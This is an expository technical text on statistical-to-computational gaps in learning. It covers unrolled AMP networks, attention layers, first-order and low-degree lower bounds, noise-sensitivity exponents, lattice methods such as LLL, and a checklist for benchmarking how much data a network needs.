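### Layers that copy AMP

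An unrolled network turns each round of an iterative algorithm into a layer and trains some of its parts. The clearest case is compressed sensing, where the task is to recover a sparse x with d entries from n linear measurements y = Ax, and A is a known Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n. One layer computes

zₜ = y − A xₜ + (Onsager correction),

xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ + Aᵀ zₜ).

The matrix and the form of the correction are fixed, and the scalar function fₜ is trainable. The network trains on examples for which x is known, and its loss is the squared error of xₜ₊₁.

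State evolution implies that each coordinate entering fₜ equals the true entry plus independent Gaussian noise. Minimizing the squared error over all scalar functions therefore gives the conditional average of the true entry given its noisy value, which is the denoiser that optimal AMP would use. The designer does not need to know the distribution of x's entries, because the network learns it from the training examples. Few examples are enough, since one signal with 10,000 coordinates supplies 10,000 pairs of noisy and true values.

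Training one layer at a time loses nothing in this setting. The noise variance in the next layer is the current squared error divided by δ, where δ is now the number of measurements per unknown. The function that minimizes the current layer's error therefore also minimizes the noise in the next layer's input.

The choice of function changes the threshold considerably. Exact recovery with many layers requires the squared error to stay below δ times the noise variance at every noise level. For a signal with a tenth of its entries nonzero and Gaussian, this condition gives:

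| Function in each layer | Measurements per unknown for exact recovery |
|---|---|
| Multiplication by a constant | 1.00 |
| Soft threshold | 0.33 |
| Learned conditional average | 0.21 |

A soft threshold moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. The remaining gap is between 0.21 and 0.10, and no method can go below 0.10. AMP has the same gap.

This argument is rigorous for a fixed number of layers in the limit of large d, if each fₜ is smooth and close to the best scalar function. It does not show that training all layers at once by gradient descent finds those functions. It also depends on the Onsager correction. Without that correction, the noise entering fₜ would not be Gaussian, and training would fit a different function. Training the matrices as well adds about nd parameters to each layer, so a handful of example signals is no longer enough.

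### Attention layers for sequences

Attention layers process a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and combine them according to how similar their projections are. They use the same projection weights at every position, which can reduce the data needed. Suppose that each sequence has M independent Gaussian tokens and that its labels give the squared projection of every token onto θ. With shared weights, each sequence provides M phase retrieval samples, so the best threshold is 1/(2M) sequences per dimension. A method that learns separate weights for each position gets only one sample per position from each sequence, so it needs 1/2 sequence per dimension. With 100 tokens, sharing weights reduces the required data by a factor of 100.

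Troiani and colleagues computed the sharp limits for deeper attention networks. In their main example, the target has two attention layers, each with one hidden direction, and the sequences have two tokens. AMP starts to recover the second layer at δ ≈ 0.14 and the first at δ ≈ 0.79. It reached the same accuracy with or without strong prior information about the weights, which suggests that no hard phase separates it from the best possible method.

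They also used SGD to train a network with the same architecture as the target, taking three consecutive steps on each batch. At δ = 15 and d = 500, the network learned the second layer almost perfectly and then learned the first. This procedure's threshold for learning both layers is therefore probably no higher than about 15, which is 19 times AMP's threshold. They did not report runs at lower δ, so the true gap could be much smaller. The experiment shows that giving a network exactly the right structure does not by itself determine how much data its training needs.

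The order of learning may not carry over to real data. When Troiani and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to classify questions, the first layer settled before the second.

### Is the network just the optimal algorithm?

One objection to all these designs is that they close the gap by building in a known algorithm. An unrolled AMP network with a fixed matrix and a trained scalar function is AMP with an estimated prior. Its success is not evidence that an ordinary network would learn message passing, and there is little reason to prefer it to AMP when the problem fits the model exactly.

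The strength of the objection depends on how much the designer supplied. The simplest graph networks of Chen and colleagues received the adjacency matrix and the node degrees, but not the edge probabilities or the update rule of belief propagation, and they still reached the two-group threshold. A skip connection adds a single number to a denoising network and carries no information about where the clusters are. In these cases the architecture lets the network represent a good solution, but training still has to find it.

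A trained network can also adapt when the model behind the algorithm is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested their network on pairs of overlapping communities from real networks. It classified 96% of nodes correctly on Amazon's co-purchasing graph and 89% on YouTube's social graph, compared with 81% and 57% for a statistical model designed for overlapping communities. A version that used undirected edge features instead of the non-backtracking operator reached 93% on Amazon and 87% on YouTube, so most of the advantage did not depend on that operator.

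Built-in structure can also be wrong for the problem. Duranthon and Zdeborová found that when a graph carries no information about the groups, any amount of convolution lowers accuracy. A diagonal parametrization with a very small initialization can do worse than ordinary weights when θ is dense. Removing the added structure from a network and retraining shows whether it was needed. Letting the classical algorithm estimate its unknown parameters from the same training examples ensures that any advantage the network still has does not come from better information about the data.

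## Recognising a gap that no known efficient method closes

A network built around the best known algorithm can match that algorithm but has no obvious way to beat it. Once a network's threshold is close to δ_alg, further work on the loss, the training or the architecture is unlikely to improve it much, provided that no efficient algorithm can beat δ_alg. Nobody has proved this for all efficient algorithms. The existing theorems cover only restricted classes of algorithms, and each class excludes some efficient ones.

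### First-order methods

Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020) proved in *The estimation error of general first order methods* that, for Gaussian inputs, no first-order method beats the best version of AMP after the same fixed number of steps. This is the result closest to neural network training. Between multiplications by the data matrix, such a method may apply any function with bounded slope to the results of all earlier steps. The class includes gradient descent and its accelerated variants. Unlike statistical-query bounds, the theorem covers methods that reuse the same samples at every step. It also covers training a network with a few neurons and fixed output weights, because a first-order method can update the weight vectors one after another.

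The proof rewrites a given method as a version of AMP followed by a processing step that does not use the data matrix. Since AMP's estimates behave like a multiple of θ plus Gaussian noise, the proof then only has to show that no other functions give a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the conditional averages in the best version. *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) simplified this argument and extended it to inputs with independent non-Gaussian entries.

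The theorem gives a bound for each number of steps, so a training curve can be compared with it step by step. Montanari and Wu made this comparison for noiseless phase retrieval with d = 400, at δ = 1.5 and δ = 2.5, starting every method from the same spectral estimate. Within ten steps, AMP reached the bound, while gradient descent and two other first-order methods stayed well below it, even with tuned step sizes. Another method came close at δ = 2.5, but it solves a whole optimization problem at each step, so the theorem does not cover it. That method took about a minute, compared with 0.02 seconds for AMP.

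The theorem's main weakness is that it only covers a number of steps that stays fixed as d grows. From a random start, even AMP needs about log d steps to find a hard direction. Celentano and colleagues therefore gave each method a hint, a vector with a small correlation c with θ. For phase retrieval with noisy labels and a sparse hidden vector, they proved that below δ_alg the final correlation is at most a constant times c, however large the fixed number of steps. So first-order training cannot turn a weak hint into a strong one below δ_alg, although the theorem does not strictly rule out a run whose length grows with d. Exhaustive search could solve the same problem with far fewer samples.

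### Low-degree polynomials

A second class consists of estimators and tests that are polynomials in the data. It includes many spectral methods, because t rounds of power iteration on D produce polynomials of degree about 2t in the inputs, and about log d rounds are usually enough. According to the low-degree conjecture, polynomials of degree slightly above log d do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm on problems that tolerate some noise.

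Consider a test that has to distinguish the real data from data whose labels are independent of the inputs. Let f be a polynomial of degree D in the inputs, whose coefficients may depend on the labels, and scale it so that f² has mean 1 on the independent data. Let A be the largest squared mean that any such f can have on the real data. As long as A stays bounded, no polynomial of this degree can tell the two cases apart reliably. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* expresses A as a sum. For s = 2 that sum simplifies, when δ is below δ_alg and D is large but well below √d, to

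A = 1/√(1 − δ/δ_alg).

In phase retrieval, A is 1.1 at δ = 0.1, 2.2 at δ = 0.4 and 7.1 at δ = 0.49. Above δ = 0.5, it grows without limit as the degree increases. The low-degree calculation therefore gives the same barrier, δ = 0.5, as the spectral and AMP analyses, without analysing a particular algorithm. Recovering θ is at least as hard as detecting that it exists, so the bound applies to recovery too.

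When s exceeds 2, A stays bounded up to about d^(s/2)/D^(s/2 − 1) samples. For s = 4 this is d²/D, so cutting the number of samples tenfold takes a polynomial of ten times the degree. Computing a general polynomial of degree D can take d^D operations, so this reduction greatly increases the computation required.

These are bounds on detection, and they say little about how accurate an efficient estimate can be above the threshold. A recent theorem settles that question for a related problem. Fu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing*, studied the spiked Wigner model, where the data are a single symmetric matrix,

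Y = θθᵀ/√d + Gaussian noise,

and the d entries of θ are independent draws from a known distribution. (They write n for the dimension.) They proved that no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than d has a smaller mean squared error than AMP in the limit. The theorem requires AMP's fixed point to be stable, which holds for almost every signal strength. Conversely, polynomials of degree about log d come as close to AMP's error as desired, and polynomials of degree proportional to d can approach the optimal error. If a polynomial of degree D corresponds to a running time of about d^D, as the low-degree heuristic assumes, then beating AMP takes almost as long as exhaustive search.

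Earlier theorems covered polynomials of much lower degree. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026) records one for constant degree. The new theorem concerns a matrix with no inputs, labels or link function, so it supports δ_alg only by analogy for phase retrieval and other single-index models. Fu and colleagues expect their proof technique to extend to other models where AMP is thought to be optimal.

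They also note that low-degree polynomials beat AMP on tensor PCA, the task of finding a hidden vector in a noisy array with three or more indices. Single-index models with s above 2 closely resemble tensor PCA, so the right benchmark for them is the d^(s/2) rate of the partial-trace estimator, and AMP's failure at a fixed sample ratio is weak evidence about what is possible.

### How noise creates a gap

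Noiseless phase retrieval has no gap between δ_IT and δ_alg for weak recovery, but a different link function can develop a large one when the labels are noisy. For the noisy labels y = √λ h(z) + ε considered earlier, with even h and standard Gaussian noise ε, the size of the gap depends on the exponent β from *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. This noise sensitivity exponent is the smallest power for which

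μ = E[h(z)^β (z² − 1)]

is not zero. When λ is small, the label carries only faint traces of h, and expanding the Gaussian density in powers of √λ gives

m(y) − 1 ≈ λ^(β/2) μ He_β(y)/β!

All lower powers of h drop out because they have no degree-2 part. Squaring and averaging over the labels yields

δ_alg ≈ β!/(μ² λ^β).

The simplest comparison is between the second and fourth Hermite polynomials, each scaled to variance 1. For the second, the label itself correlates with z² − 1, so β = 1. For the fourth, only the square of the label correlates with z² − 1, and the useful part of that square is weaker by a further factor of √λ.

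| | (z² − 1)/√2 | (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 2 |
| μ | √2 | 8 |
| δ_IT for small λ | 1/(2λ) | about 2/λ |
| δ_alg for small λ | 1/(2λ) | 1/(32λ²) |
| δ_IT at λ = 0.0001 | 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| δ_alg at λ = 0.0001 | 5,000 | about 3 million |

Exhaustive search avoids the extra loss because it compares the labels with the whole function h(w·x) for each candidate w. At the true direction, the match is equally strong for both functions. But for the fourth polynomial, the match grows only as the fourth power of the candidate's correlation with the true direction, so a slightly better guess barely improves it. At δ_IT the correlation of the best possible estimate jumps from zero to about 0.9, and an efficient algorithm cannot reach that estimate through gradual improvement.

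These formulas are accurate only when the signal is very weak. For the fourth polynomial, the second term in the expansion of 1/δ_alg is about 290λ times the first, so the simple formula is already unusable at λ = 0.01 and δ_alg has to be computed from the full conditional average. Large exponents are also rare. When s = 2, every even polynomial of degree below 20 has β ≤ 2, and higher values require careful construction.

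The exponent β determines whether labelling each input several times reduces the total number of labels needed. Averaging r labels per input multiplies λ by r. If β = 2 and rλ remains small, δ_alg falls by a factor of r², so the total number of labels falls by a factor of r. If β = 1, repeated labelling reduces the number of inputs needed but not the number of labels.

Several hidden directions can produce the same gap without any label noise. Suppose the label is the sum of h over p hidden projections, divided by √p. For any one direction, the other p − 1 terms act like Gaussian noise, so λ is effectively 1/p. For even h, the paper proves that δ_alg grows as p^β when p is large, and calculates that δ_IT is of order p. With β = 2, doubling the number of directions doubles δ_IT but quadruples δ_alg.

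If h is not even, a network can learn the average of the hidden directions from very little data. All its neurons then point the same way, and the error levels off until they start to specialize in different directions. According to a non-rigorous calculation in the same paper, specialization is possible in principle once δ is about p. But when β exceeds 1, AMP does not specialize at any δ that grows more slowly than p^1.5. A plateau with all neurons aligned may therefore reflect a hard problem rather than bad training.

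### Algebraic methods that beat the bounds

Some noiseless problems have efficient solutions below these supposed barriers. The oldest example is parity with inputs of ±1, where the label is the product of an unknown subset of the coordinates. Writing each −1 as 1 and each +1 as 0 turns every sample into a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than d samples. Statistical-query and low-degree methods cannot do this for large subsets. (Elimination does not help with the sign of a product of projections onto arbitrary directions, because that label is not linear in any known bits.)

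Noiseless phase retrieval is another exception. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, showed that d + 1 samples are enough to recover θ exactly in polynomial time, as an earlier algorithm of the same kind had also done. The idea is to recover the missing signs. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so we can compute numbers cᵢ, not all zero, for which Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with θ gives

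Σ cᵢ√yᵢ εᵢ = 0,

where εᵢ = ±1 is the sign of the projection of sample i. The numbers cᵢ√yᵢ are known, so the signs form a relation with very small integer coefficients between known real numbers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL), which searches for short vectors in a lattice, can find this relation. Once the signs are known, θ follows from ordinary linear equations.

At least one efficient algorithm succeeds in the hard phase between δ = 1 and 1.128, where AMP stalls. The weak-recovery threshold stays at δ = 1/2 because no method, efficient or not, works below it.

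*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with a much larger gap. The data are Gaussian except along one hidden direction, where every value is exactly +1 or −1. These values match a Gaussian's first three moments, so low-degree methods must use the fourth and need about d² samples. LLL recovers the direction from d + 1 samples, and no method can reliably do so from d − 1.

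### Why a little noise destroys these methods

Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so errors in the labels accumulate. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 500 equations is correct with probability ½ + ½ · 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 50.002%. With d = 1,000, sums of this length are typical, so the answer is practically random.

At d = 100, LLL's worst-case guarantee requires data precise to more than roughly 5,000 binary digits, while an ordinary double-precision number has 53. The guarantee allows LLL to return a relation with coefficients around 2⁵⁰. There are about 2^5,000 integer vectors of that size, and by chance some of them satisfy the equation to roughly 5,000 digits, so only more precise data can exclude them. Rounding the labels to double precision therefore adds too much noise for the guarantee, although LLL often does better than its worst case. Its running time is also an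 obstacle, growing at least as d⁶ in the standard analysis.

Under a standard assumption in cryptography, noise makes some problems hard for all efficient algorithms. Song and colleagues considered labels cos(2πγ θ·x) with a frequency γ of at least 2√d. Without noise, the LLL algorithm learns θ from d + 1 samples. If an adversary can change each label by an amount that shrinks only as a power of 1/d, an efficient algorithm that predicts noticeably better than a constant could be used to solve lattice problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Exhaustive search still works with about d log d samples. This evidence covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including any used to train a network, but the proof depends on the rapidly oscillating link function and does not extend to phase retrieval.

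Gradient training is unlikely to discover an algebraic method by itself, because its updates change smoothly with the labels. Suppose each step multiplies the effect of a small label error by at most a constant. After a number of steps proportional to log d, the effect has grown by at most a fixed power of d, so errors below a suitable power of 1/d do not change the result. A run of this length that solved the noiseless problem would therefore also solve it with noise of that size, which makes elimination and LLL fail.

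This argument does not apply to much longer runs. Song and colleagues note that SGD can in principle imitate any polynomial-time algorithm. But that result relies on a network built for the purpose, which amounts to writing the algorithm into it in advance.

### Deciding when to stop

1. Write down the link function, the noise, the distribution of the inputs and everything known about the hidden vector. Find s. If s = 2, compute δ_alg with the noise included. If s is larger, use the d^(s/2) rate and the constant of the partial-trace estimator.
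2. Run the corresponding algorithm on the same data sets as the network, with the same success criterion. If s = 1, δ_alg is zero, so compare the sample ratios at which the two methods reach a fixed correlation.
3. Divide the network's measured requirement by that of the algorithm. When the requirement grows faster than d, compare the fitted exponents first and then the constants.

If the algorithm succeeds where the network fails, the cause is the network or its training. The ratio from step 3 is the largest factor by which any known repair can reduce the data needed. In phase retrieval, for example, the GeLU neuron has a threshold of 6, while the algorithm's is 0.5. A network can also have the right exponent but a poor constant. On a problem with s = 4, a network trained with perturbed weights needed dozens of times more data than the partial-trace estimator.

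If the ratio is close to one and exhaustive search would need far fewer samples, the problem is hard for every known efficient method. Changing the data then makes more sense than changing the network. Less label noise, a rough initial estimate of θ or knowledge of its structure can each reduce the number of samples an efficient method needs, as can more computation when s exceeds 2. Lattice reduction is worth trying only if d is small and the labels are exact to very many digits.

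A ratio well below one usually means that the benchmark is wrong. At small d, a network can succeed below the asymptotic threshold, and a lenient criterion can count random weights as a success. The hidden vector may also be easier to guess than the formula assumes. If a tenth of its entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the all-ones vector has a correlation of 0.32 with it without using any data.

Using the wrong benchmark can also make a network seem much less efficient than it is. Suppose the label says whether |z| exceeds its median, and a network needs δ = 6. Compared with the noiseless threshold of 1.36, the network seems to waste more than three quarters of its data. But if random errors have flipped a quarter of the labels, δ_alg is 5.4, and no known efficient method would reduce the requirement by more than about 10%.
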